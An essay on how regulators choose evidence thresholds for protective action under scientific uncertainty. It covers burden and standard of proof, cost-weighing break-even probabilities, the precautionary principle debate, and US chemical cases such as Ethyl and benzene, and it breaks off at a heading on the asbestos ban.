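# How regulators choose evidence thresholds for acting before scientific certainty

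## What an evidence threshold is

An evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence that is enough to trigger a protective action. Regulators need one because they have to decide now whether to step in, while research into whether a chemical causes cancer, or whether a crab can feel pain, may take decades and may never reach certainty. Governments have written such thresholds into their laws on chemicals, epidemics and the treatment of animals, and AI companies have more recently adopted some for their most capable models. The thresholds and the reasons people give for them differ widely.

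In May 2011 a rare strain of the bacterium *E. coli* began to kill people in Germany. Epidemiologists suspected salad vegetables, and officials named Spanish cucumbers as the likely source after laboratory tests found harmful *E. coli* on them. Further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain. Spanish growers said the mistake cost them $200 million a week, according to Food Safety News' *2011 outbreak of rare E. coli strain was costly for Europe* (2015). Saying nothing would also have been risky, in an outbreak that infected 3,950 people and killed 53. German officials withdrew their claim about the cucumbers on 31 May. Officials in Lower Saxony did not identify the true source, locally grown sprouts, until 5 June, according to Produce Processing's *European E. Coli*.

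Patients' memories had helped to mislead the investigators. *German Outbreak of Escherichia Coli O104* compared 26 patients with 81 control subjects. Of the patients, 88 per cent recalled eating cucumbers and only 25 per cent recalled sprouts. The comparison still pointed to sprouts because the patients' odds of having eaten them were nearly six times those of the controls, though with so few people the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 29. European officials tested more than 10,000 food samples and never found the outbreak strain, according to Food Safety News' *Europe's O104 outbreak 2011's most important food safety story* (2011), and cafeteria billing records eventually helped to identify the source. The kind of evidence therefore mattered as much as the amount. If officials had needed a food sample carrying the outbreak strain before naming a product, they would have spared the Spanish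 growers but could never have warned anyone about the sprouts.

### Four choices inside every rule

A rule for acting under uncertainty combines four choices that people often confuse. The evidence threshold sets which findings trigger the rule, such as one animal study or several cases of illness in people. The action rule sets what the regulator must do next, from issuing a warning to imposing a ban. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing. The standard of proof is how convincing that evidence must be, from reasonable suspicion to near certainty.

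Take an invented stain repellent, velarin, which manufacturers spray on sofas. One sound study found kidney damage in rats at high doses, and no study has found damage in people. The regulator's scientific advisers, weighing everything they have, put the chance that household use damages kidneys at 40 per cent, which leaves a 60 per cent chance that it is safe. Suppose that under the law one sound animal study is enough to call a substance into question. The maker must then show, with a probability of at least 75 per cent, that household use is safe, and the regulator must ban the substance from household goods if the maker fails. Changing one choice at a time, with the science left exactly as it is, gives these results:

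| Change to the rule | What happens | Result for velarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | The maker needs 75% and has 60% | Banned from household goods |
| Evidence threshold: only a study that finds damage in people counts | No such study exists, so the maker has nothing to answer | Stays on sale |
| Burden of proof: the regulator must show harm | The regulator needs 75% and has 40% | Stays on sale |
| Standard of proof: more likely than not | The maker needs just over 50% and has 60% | Stays on sale |
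| Action rule: a warning label replaces the ban | The maker still falls short | Stays on sale with a label |

The burden of proof decides the outcome when neither side can meet the standard of proof. If the standard is 75 per cent, this happens whenever the probability of harm is between 25 and 75 per cent, and the side that carries the burden loses. If the standard is "more likely than not", the burden decides only ties and cases in which nobody has any evidence.

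Cases without evidence are common, however. David Gee, writing in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), warns against mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm" when nobody has done the research. A scientist can respond to such a gap by calling for more studies, but a court has to decide the case. As the National Academies describe it, a party that fails to convince the jury loses, whatever further research might have shown. A regulator's position is closer to the court's, because deciding to wait for more studies leaves the product on the market in the meantime.

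### False alarms and missed harms

A false alarm is protective action against a danger that turns out to be absent or slight. A missed harm is harm that occurs because regulators acted too late or not at all. These correspond to false positives and false negatives in statistics. German authorities made both errors in May 2011, during an E. coli outbreak caused by contaminated sprouts, when they warned against cucumbers but not sprouts.

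Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but increases false alarms. Suppose a regulator is assessing 100 substances. Its advisers give 40 of them a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, another 40 a 40 per cent chance, and the remaining 20 an 80 per cent chance. Suppose also that these estimates are reliable, meaning that 40 per cent of the substances rated at 40 per cent are harmful, and likewise for the other groups. Then 40 substances are harmful, with 8, 16 and 16 in the three groups. If the regulator acts only at 75 per cent or above, it restricts the top 20, of which four are harmless, and leaves 24 harmful ones on sale. If it acts at 33 per cent, it restricts 60, which cuts missed harms to eight but raises false alarms to 28. Moving the threshold cannot lower both numbers, because the advisers cannot tell which substances within a group are harmful. Better evidence can lower both.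 If a new test showed which of the middle 40 were harmful, the regulator would have four false alarms and eight missed harms at either threshold.

*Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of tropical cyclones by 11 researchers. At the conventional standard of more than 95 per cent, the researchers had low confidence in any human influence on cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When they asked instead what was more likely than not, ten of the 11 saw a detectable rise since the early 1980s in the average intensity of the strongest cyclones worldwide, and eight concluded that human-caused warming had contributed to it. They needed no new measurements to reach these later answers, though the two sets of answers are not fully comparable, because the later ones concern a global average and rest on each researcher's own judgement.

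Lloyd and colleagues accept that the lower standard brings more false attributions, and they decline to say which error is worse, a question science alone cannot answer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects histories of hazards that regulators were slow to control. It treats the choice of a level of proof as a political decision with ethical implications, because that choice changes how large the consequences of being wrong are and who bears them.

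### Hazard, risk and proportionality

Rules also differ in whether they require evidence of hazard or of risk. A hazard is the ability to cause harm, while risk is the chance and size of harm given actual exposure. The rat study is evidence that velarin is a hazard. Its risk depends on how much passes from the sofa into the people who sit there, and the same substance sealed inside a factory machine might pose almost no risk. A laboratory can test for hazards before anyone has bought the product, so a regulator who acts on evidence of hazard can act early, but will also restrict some substances that would never have hurt anyone.

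The European Environment Agency uses "risk" more narrowly, for dangers whose effects and probabilities are both known, as those of asbestos have been since 1965. It uses "uncertainty" where the probabilities are unknown, and "ignorance" where the effect itself is unforeseen, as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer was before 1974. An estimate like the 40 per cent for velarin is hard to defend under uncertainty and impossible to defend under ignorance.

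Proportionality requires that a measure be no heavier than the possible harm and the evidence justify. In Gee's version, the likely costs of avoiding harm must not grossly outweigh the likely benefits, so a measure may cost somewhat more than it will probably save. This requirement ties the action rule to the strength of the evidence. Gee's chapter for the agency quotes a well-known illustration from 1965 by the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill. Hill would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since a mistake would do no great harm. He would replace a suspect oil in a workplace on fair evidence. He would want very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked or stop smoking.

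Hill's ranking is based on the consequences of a false alarm and gives little weight to those of missing a real harm. If it gave them more, cigarettes might rank much lower, since by Gee's account more than 40 years of research and public argument passed before governments acted on what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer.

### What the Rio Declaration leaves open

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

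Under the Rio wording, an official may no longer dismiss a warning solely because it is not yet certain, but the wording doesn't set how much evidence is enough. An official who insists on a probability of 95 per cent before acting can claim to comply, since 95 per cent is less than full certainty, and so can one who acts at 5 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists other gaps: how plausible a threat has to be, which damage counts as serious or irreversible, and what counts as a precautionary measure. Gee objects to the string of negatives in the Rio wording. The European Environment Agency's own definition is affirmative and easier to read, but it calls for "an appropriate strength of scientific evidence" that depends on the case, which leaves the amount of evidence just as open.

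The vagueness has caused disputes. In a declaration on the North Sea, ministers called for action against potentially damaging substances even where there was no scientific evidence "to prove a causal link" between emissions and effects. Critics took this as permission to act without evidence. Gee replies that the ministers had waived only the requirement for proof of a causal link, and that plausible evidence of a link is a much lower requirement.

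### A ladder of standards of proof

Lawyers already have names for many of the points between a suspicion and a proof. Charles Weiss (2003), in *Scientific Uncertainty and Science-Based Precaution*, drew on this vocabulary for a scale of scientific uncertainty, with beef hormones, ozone depletion and climate change among his subjects. Gee attaches rough probabilities to what he calls strengths of evidence, following the approach of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. These are his five bands, with some of his examples:

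| Strength of evidence | Typical wording | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong (90–99%) | Beyond all reasonable doubt | Most criminal law |
| Strong (65–90%) | Sufficient scientific evidence | Trade restrictions that protect health, under world trade rules |
| Moderate (33–65%) | Balance of probabilities; reasonable grounds for concern | Much civil law; the European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution |
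| Weak (10–33%) | Scientific suspicion of risk | Precautionary action under Sweden's 1973 chemical law |
| Very weak (1–10%) | Low risk | Household fire insurance |

Acting on the lowest level of evidence can be sensible. Households, for example, buy fire insurance even though they think a fire is unlikely, because the premium is small and the loss would be ruinous. A single rule can also use several levels. A 1984 compensation scheme for radiation workers at British Nuclear Fuels, another of Gee's examples, gave partial compensation when the probability that work had caused the illness was between 20 and 50 per cent, and full compensation when it was higher.

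The percentages are best read as Gee's interpretation. In court, "balance of probabilities" means more than 50 per cent, so a claimant whose evidence fell in the lower half of Gee's moderate band would lose. The agency's 2001 volume put "reasonable grounds for concern" at the bottom of its range of levels of proof, but in 2013 there were two bands below it. Gee also places statistical significance in the top band, although it does not measure how probable a cause is. Chance alone would produce a result significant at the 5 per cent level less than one time in twenty, but this does not make the suspected cause 95 per cent probable.

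Interpretations vary even more when a threshold is stated in words without numbers. American courts have taken "reasonable medical certainty" to mean anything from just over 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, according to *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*. In a survey that Lloyd and colleagues cite, people without a scientific background took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean 65 to 75 per cent, although the panel uses it to mean at least 90 per cent. When a legislature states a threshold only in words, the people who apply the law largely decide how strong the evidence must be.

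Five views of where the threshold belongs are used in practice. Advocates of cost weighing would act once the expected cost of waiting exceeds the expected cost of acting, so the break-even probability differs from case to case. The approach associated with United States chemical law requires the regulator to show a significant risk before acting. European chemical law places more of the burden on producers, who must supply evidence that their substances are safe. Supporters of animal sentience laws accept fairly modest evidence that an animal can have feelings such as pain or pleasure, and in return they limit the response the laws require. Pandemic rules allow health authorities to act on early signals, because an outbreak can grow while they investigate.

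## The case for weighing the cost of each mistake

Advocates of cost weighing argue that the right evidence threshold depends on the severity of the harm and the cost of preventing it. In their view, a regulator who can prevent a grave harm cheaply should act on slight evidence, while one whose only remedy is ruinously expensive should wait for much more. Their reasoning follows the most widely accepted rule in decision theory, maximising expected utility. To apply it, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning $100. A buyer who values every dollar equally should pay at most $50 for it.

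### The break-even probability

Suppose a protective measure costs C. If the suspected danger is real, it will cause a loss L, and the measure would prevent a share e of that loss. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. A regulator who does nothing faces an expected loss of pL. A regulator who acts pays C whatever the truth turns out to be, and still faces the part of the loss that the measure fails to prevent, which makes C + p(1 − e)L in all. Acting is the cheaper course when

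C + p(1 − e)L < pL, or, after rearranging, p > C/(eL).

If the measure costs $1 million, the loss would be $50 million and the measure would prevent 80 per cent of it, the break-even probability is 1/(0.8 × 50), or 2.5 per cent. Changing one input at a time moves it a long way:

| Change | Calculation | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/(0.8 × 50) | 2.5% |
| The measure costs $10 million | 10/(0.8 × 50) | 25% |
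| The loss would be $5 million | 1/(0.8 × 5) | 25% |
| The loss would be $500 million | 1/(0.8 × 500) | 0.25% |
| The measure prevents only 20% of the loss | 1/(0.2 × 50) | 10% |
| The measure costs $50 million | 50/(0.8 × 50) | Never (125%) |

In the last row, the measure costs more than the harm it would prevent, so it is not worth taking even if the danger is certain.

Comparing the two mistakes gives the same result. In the original case, a false alarm wastes $1 million. A missed harm costs $39 million more than acting would have, because not acting saves $1 million but allows $40 million of preventable loss. The regulator should therefore accept up to 39 false alarms to avoid one missed harm, which means acting when the probability of harm is at least 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. By this reasoning, "more likely than not" is the right standard only when the two mistakes cost the same. A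 regulator who insists on a 95 per cent probability of harm acts as if a false alarm cost 19 times as much as a missed harm.

Comparing how bad each mistake is also lets a regulator choose between the 75 per cent and 33 per cent thresholds in the earlier example of 100 substances. The lower threshold led to 16 fewer missed harms but 24 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed harm is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

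Each possible measure has its own break-even point. Suppose the regulator could require a warning label that costs $100,000 and prevents 20 per cent of the same $50 million loss. The regulator should do nothing if p is below 1 per cent, because the label would cost more than the loss it could be expected to prevent. It should require the label between 1 and 3 per cent, and take the $1 million measure above 3 per cent, where the extra protection justifies the extra cost. On this view, the calculation already makes the response proportionate to the risk, so regulators need no separate rule for proportionality.

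### Waiting for better evidence

So far the regulator has had to act now or never, but regulators can usually also wait for a study. Suppose p is 10 per cent and a study due in a year will show whether the danger is real. Acting now has an expected cost of $2 million. Waiting lowers this to $1.1 million if no harm will occur in the meantime and the measure will work just as well next year, because the regulator will pay for the measure only if the danger proves real. The $900,000 difference is the value of the information and the most the regulator should pay for the study.

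But delay is often harmful. Suppose the substance builds up in groundwater, so that a measure taken next year would prevent only 60 per cent of the loss. Waiting then has an expected cost of $2.1 million, slightly more than acting at once. The threshold for acting before the study arrives is about 9 per cent, well above the original 2.5 per cent. If the regulator could instead lift the measure after a year, having spent only $100,000 of the $1 million, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent. The threshold therefore depends a good deal on which mistake is easier to undo.

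In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) made the classic economic argument for keeping options open. If a wilderness cannot be restored after development and its value is uncertain, preserving it has the added benefit that people may learn what it is worth while they can still choose. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD adds that a policy's costs may also be irreversible, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. For example, a factory cannot recover what it spent on filters if the pollutant is later found to be harmless. The argument therefore favours early protection against permanent damage, but it also favours delay when the money spent on a policy cannot be recovered.

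*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) tests whether the prospect of better science is a reason to be careful now, even if nothing is irreversible. In its two-period model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the eventual damage depends on their total consumption, as it does with carbon dioxide accumulating in the atmosphere. The paper compares two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects better information before the second period.

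Expecting to learn has two opposite effects in the model. A society that will know more can fit its later consumption to the facts, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices today. This favours a strategy of "learn then act". But its later consumption also becomes less predictable, because it will depend on what scientists find, and people who save more when their future is uncertain will consume less now. Economists call this tendency prudence. For a utility function v, they measure prudence by −v‴/v″ and risk aversion by −v″/v′.

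Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better information reduces consumption today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. In the standard case of constant relative risk aversion, this requires relative risk aversion to be below one, and published estimates range from 0.1 to 100. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of learning cut the best level of early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when the stock of pollution was irreversible. With relative risk aversion of 2 and reversible pollution, the prospect of learning raised early consumption. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to stay more flexible under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis. Permanent damage gives a regulator a better justification for acting before a study is finished than uncertainty alone.

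### Value judgments inside the science

The calculations above treat p as a number that scientists give the regulator before costs are considered. Some philosophers doubt that the two steps can be kept separate. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want great confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

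One answer is that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept the hypothesis. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 40 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40 per cent, and needs enough evidence for that too. This reply is not decisive because, as MacGillivray (2019) points out in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, scientists can include their doubts about a probability in the probability itself, and can also say how far they expect new data to shift it.

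Douglas's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* is stronger because it concerns choices that scientists make long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and regulators came to rely on its slides of female rats' livers. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the United States Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three readings produced three different sets of tumour counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed among themselves and settled the classifications by majority vote.

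Pathologists can make dioxin look safer than it may be by classing every borderline growth as harmless, or more dangerous by classing them all as cancer. Regulators who see only the final counts cannot tell which error the pathologists preferred. Douglas reports that Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because the livers of the most heavily dosed rats showed visible signs of poisoning. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, and with 50 animals at each dose, such a study cannot detect one extra cancer per hundred.

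MacGillivray objects that nobody elected scientists to decide which social costs matter more, and that agencies often fix such choices in advance through guidelines. He grants that the value judgment then passes to whoever writes the guidelines. He proposes that analysts run several models, show how the answer changes with each assumption, and put values into an explicit decision analysis. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, doubts that advisers can keep values out altogether, for fundamental practical reasons.

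MacGillivray's arrangement helps anyone using the break-even formula avoid double counting, because C and L already contain the cost of each mistake. If the pathologists have leaned towards "cancer" to protect the public, p is too high, and a regulator who then applies a 2.5 per cent threshold has counted the same concern twice. The pathologists could avoid this by giving one count with the borderline growths and one without. If both counts put p above the threshold, the regulator can act without settling the dispute.

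### Unknown odds, extreme losses and unequal burdens

Weighing costs often requires only a rough range for p, although a common complaint is that nobody knows its value. If the threshold is 2.5 per cent and experts' estimates run from 5 to 40 per cent, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. It does if the estimates run from 1 to 10 per cent, and further research may then be worth paying for. Cases are harder when nobody has thought of the harm, as with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, because L is then missing as well as p. No version of the formula can help, and a regulator needs some other reason for caution, such as the fact that a substance persists in the environment for centuries. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, name one reason that economists recognise, which is a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown.

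Daniel Steel makes a related complaint in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. According to Manson's review, Steel thinks that relying on cost-benefit analysis alone leads to paralysis, because it allows precaution only when someone can show that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. That may well happen in practice, but the formula needs only a best estimate of p. The paralysis comes from making the regulator prove that estimate to a high standard, which is a choice about the burden and standard of proof.

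Very large losses create a different problem. If L is $50 trillion and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to one in 40 million. No expert can tell a probability of one in 40 million from one in 40 billion, so almost any frightening story would justify spending the money. One remedy is a *de minimis* rule, under which regulators ignore risks below some very small probability. Agencies use such rules, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and many risks just below it could add up to a serious one. Another remedy is to consider extreme losses from acting as well as from not acting, since drastic preventive measures may themselves carry a small chance of catastrophe.

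Some defenders of precaution build the dominance of extreme losses into their theory. Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, rank outcomes much as a dictionary orders words, comparing catastrophes first and ordinary gains and losses only to break ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, says their model keeps every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, the assumption that an ordinary benefit can outweigh a small enough chance of disaster. In its simplest form, the model sets the break-even probability at zero for any measure that makes a catastrophe less likely, however slightly. Few people would accept that in full, since they tolerate small risks of disaster when they drive cars and build dams. Yet Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*,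 proved impossibility results for two plausible formulations of the principle, which show how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, have since used the dictionary ranking to work out how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes.

The third objection is about fairness. The formula adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them, so a dollar saved by a manufacturer cancels a dollar of harm to people living near its factory. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, doubts that it is fair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another. False alarms can be just as unfair. During the 2011 *E. coli* outbreak, Spanish growers bore the cost of a false warning meant to protect people in Germany.

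Advocates of cost weighing can give more weight to losses that fall on people who gain nothing from the activity. Doubling the weight of the $50 million loss halves the threshold, to 1.25 per cent. They can also require those who gain to compensate those who lose. But weights will not satisfy someone who believes that people have a right not to be poisoned for others' profit, whatever the totals, and compensation cannot help people who have already died. I think the objection stands on this point, and a regulator who uses the formula should at least publish who bears the losses and who benefits alongside the totals.

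### Whether precaution contradicts itself

Supporters of cost weighing have also attacked the main alternative, the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this "literally paralyzing" because every course, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment, so the strong principle forbids all of them. If a regulator bans velarin, the invented stain repellent from the previous section, manufacturers may switch to a substitute that nobody has studied, and the same principle forbids the switch. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, recommends balancing costs against benefits instead.

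Peterson uses clinical trials as an example. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after receiving a new antibody called TGN1412. Peterson reads the precautionary principle as prohibiting most such trials, although they are the only way to learn whether a drug is safe and effective.

Peterson also has a formal argument, which he first published in 2006. He proved that no ranking of actions can meet all four of these conditions:

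- Precaution: if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, prefer the other act.
- Dominance: prefer an act that turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in some case.
- Archimedes: if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a less good one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would make up for it exactly.
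- Total order: the ranking covers every pair of acts and is consistent, so that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

Peterson regards the last three as basic to rational choice and gives up precaution.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects some of its premises. He argues that people who want to avoid fatal outcomes whatever the benefit have already rejected the Archimedean condition, so their view unsurprisingly conflicts with it. He also objects to Peterson's formulation of precaution in a refined version of the theorem, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, for illustration, that one repair method has a 10 per cent chance of killing the team, all from one scenario, while another could kill it in any of five scenarios, each with a probability of about 6 per cent.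 Peterson's condition favours the second method because 6 is less than 10, but no advocate of precaution would choose it, since its total chance of killing the team is 30 per cent.

Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the theorem's logic. That is true, but the dispute was always about the premises, and Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). The theorem shows that a person who refuses to trade fatal risks against ordinary benefits must give up a condition that weighing the cost of each mistake depends on, but it doesn't show that refusing is irrational.

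Peterson would keep precaution as a rule about what to believe. Under this rule, risk assessors should prefer false positives to false negatives, and the TGN1412 team should have presumed the antibody dangerous and not dosed all six volunteers at almost the same time. This advice is sensible for a trial, but a regulator who follows it and also uses a low break-even threshold repeats the double counting in the rat liver case.

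Steel offers the fullest defence of precaution as a rule for action. He describes the critics' case as a dilemma in which a weak principle is trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and a strong one is incoherent. He concedes that requiring a minimum level of evidence does not remove the incoherence, because the evidence that the precaution itself is harmful may also reach that level. He responds by making proportionality more exact. In his account, a version of the principle names a harm, a level of knowledge about its cause, and a precaution to take when both conditions hold. Steel then adds two requirements, which Manson sets out. Consistency means that a version may not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that a version consistently recommends.

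Steel uses the example of climate policy. He argues that climate change could severely harm many millions of people, which counts as a catastrophe, while an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, which does not count as one. A rule against catastrophes therefore supports the tax and gives no reason to oppose it. Velarin is a harder case. If the rule is to ban any substance that damages kidneys in one sound animal study, and velarin's only substitute has also failed such a study, the rule is inconsistent and the regulator has to change it, perhaps by requiring more severe damage before a ban.

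Requiring consistency does answer Sunstein's charge of paralysis, because it rules out any version of the principle that forbids everything. But someone still has to decide how severe the damage must be to justify a ban, and it is hard to see how to do that without comparing the harm a ban would cause with the harm it would prevent. Manson complains that Steel leaves "catastrophe" undefined and gives no method for comparing a health catastrophe with an economic one. He also thinks Steel counts harms two or three times, because Steel wants precaution to guide the scientists' methods, the government's choice of decision rule and the regulator's final decision.

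## The case for showing significant risk first: United States chemical law

The break-even formula leaves open who must supply its numbers. Under a second view, which American courts and lawmakers developed largely in disputes over chemicals, the government must supply them. An agency must show that a danger is significant before it restricts anyone.

Supporters of this view point out that restrictions can also do harm. A ban can close a plant or push manufacturers towards a substitute that turns out to be worse. Agencies also make mistakes, and because toxicologists can find a harmful dose of almost any substance, an agency that needed only a suspicion could restrict almost anything. Companies have a right to challenge a rule in court, and judges can check the agency's reasoning only if the agency has put its findings and evidence in a written record. Courts have differed widely on how much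 the record must show.

### Leaded petrol

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control a petrol additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA used this power to order a gradual cut in petrol's lead content, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. Its evidence was only suggestive. People also take in lead from food, water and old paint, so nobody could trace a particular illness to exhaust fumes. EPA relied instead on estimates of how much airborne lead the body absorbs, blood surveys, and the hypothesis that city children swallow lead in street dust.

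Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers sued and initially won. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) summarizes that ruling, which required EPA to show that exhaust adds a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount causes a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule, five to four. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that endangering people means putting them at risk, so an agency may act before anyone can prove harm. The court observed that agencies are "unequipped with crystal balls" and must sometimes decide on conflicting evidence or almost none.

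Wright allowed EPA to draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and suspected relationships, without proving every step by which exhaust caused illness. He also held that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. This is close to the cost-weighing rule, except that it leaves out the cost of the measure.

EPA still had to show a significant risk of harm, which was its own reading of "will endanger," and the judges went through its studies in detail. A 2011 commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter suggests that Wright could fit the rule into ordinary judicial review only by playing down how unusual EPA's predictions were. Congress sided with Wright in 1977, when it rewrote the test to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health.

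### Benzene: one in a thousand and one in a billion

The Supreme Court was stricter four years later. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had cut the permitted concentration of benzene in air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, but Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980) calls the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". OSHA's policy was to presume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. By OSHA's figures, employers would have had to spend about $266 million on equipment. Refineries that produced benzene would have spent about $82,000 for each of the 300 workers they protected.

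In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five justices rejected the new limit without agreeing on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, the largest group among the five, concluded that Congress wanted to eliminate significant harm and had not required absolute safety, so OSHA had to find a significant risk before tightening a limit. Scientists suspected that thousands of workplace substances caused cancer, and Stevens thought OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs on users of these substances for little or no discernible benefit.

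Stevens illustrated the word "significant" with two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. The agency has to use its judgment between these odds, which differ by a factor of a million. The difference in risk is smaller than that, because the first figure is for one drink and the second is for regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of chlorinated water a day for 75 years has about 137,000 drinks, which at one in a billion each gives a lifetime risk of roughly one in 7,300.

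According to the U.S. Supreme Court syllabus, Stevens and two of his colleagues also required OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million presented a significant risk. Using one cut-off for the probability that a risk exists and another for its size can produce odd results. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that solvent A kills one exposed worker in 100 and a 70 per cent chance that it is harmless, while solvent B certainly kills one in 1,000. Among 10,000 exposed workers, the expected number of deaths is 30 from A and 10 from B. If one in a thousand counts as significant, the agency can restrict B but not A, whereas an advocate of cost weighing would start with A.

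Stevens softened the requirement by allowing OSHA to use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support, even if they err towards overprotection. An agency might use such assumptions to get solvent A past the halfway mark, but it would then be making a value judgment within the science, as in the rat liver case.

*Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* opens with a remark Stevens made at the oral argument: "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the ruling placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

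The limit stayed at 10 parts per million until 1987, when OSHA adopted 1 part per million. OSHA estimated that 45 years of work at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, almost a hundred times Stevens's example of a significant risk. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989) estimated in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation of occupational exposure to benzene* that exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The Court does not bear all of the responsibility, because OSHA had not tried to show a significant risk in 1978 and took seven years to replace the invalidated rule.

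### The Toxic Substances Control Act and its catch

In October 1976, a few months after the Ethyl decision, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Act covers most industrial chemicals and directs EPA to regulate those that present an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". It let about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stay on the market without review. To restrict one, EPA had to support its case with substantial evidence and choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection.

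The Act also allowed EPA to require a manufacturer to test a chemical only after finding that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or reached people or the environment in substantial quantities. For many chemicals, EPA therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could order tests to look for it. The D.C. Circuit eased this requirement in 1988 by accepting any suspicion with more than a theoretical basis, but EPA still had to write a full regulation each time, which could take years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000. Rothschild (2024) notes that the vast majority of chemicals in use have never been tested for safety.

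### How the first asbestos ban failed

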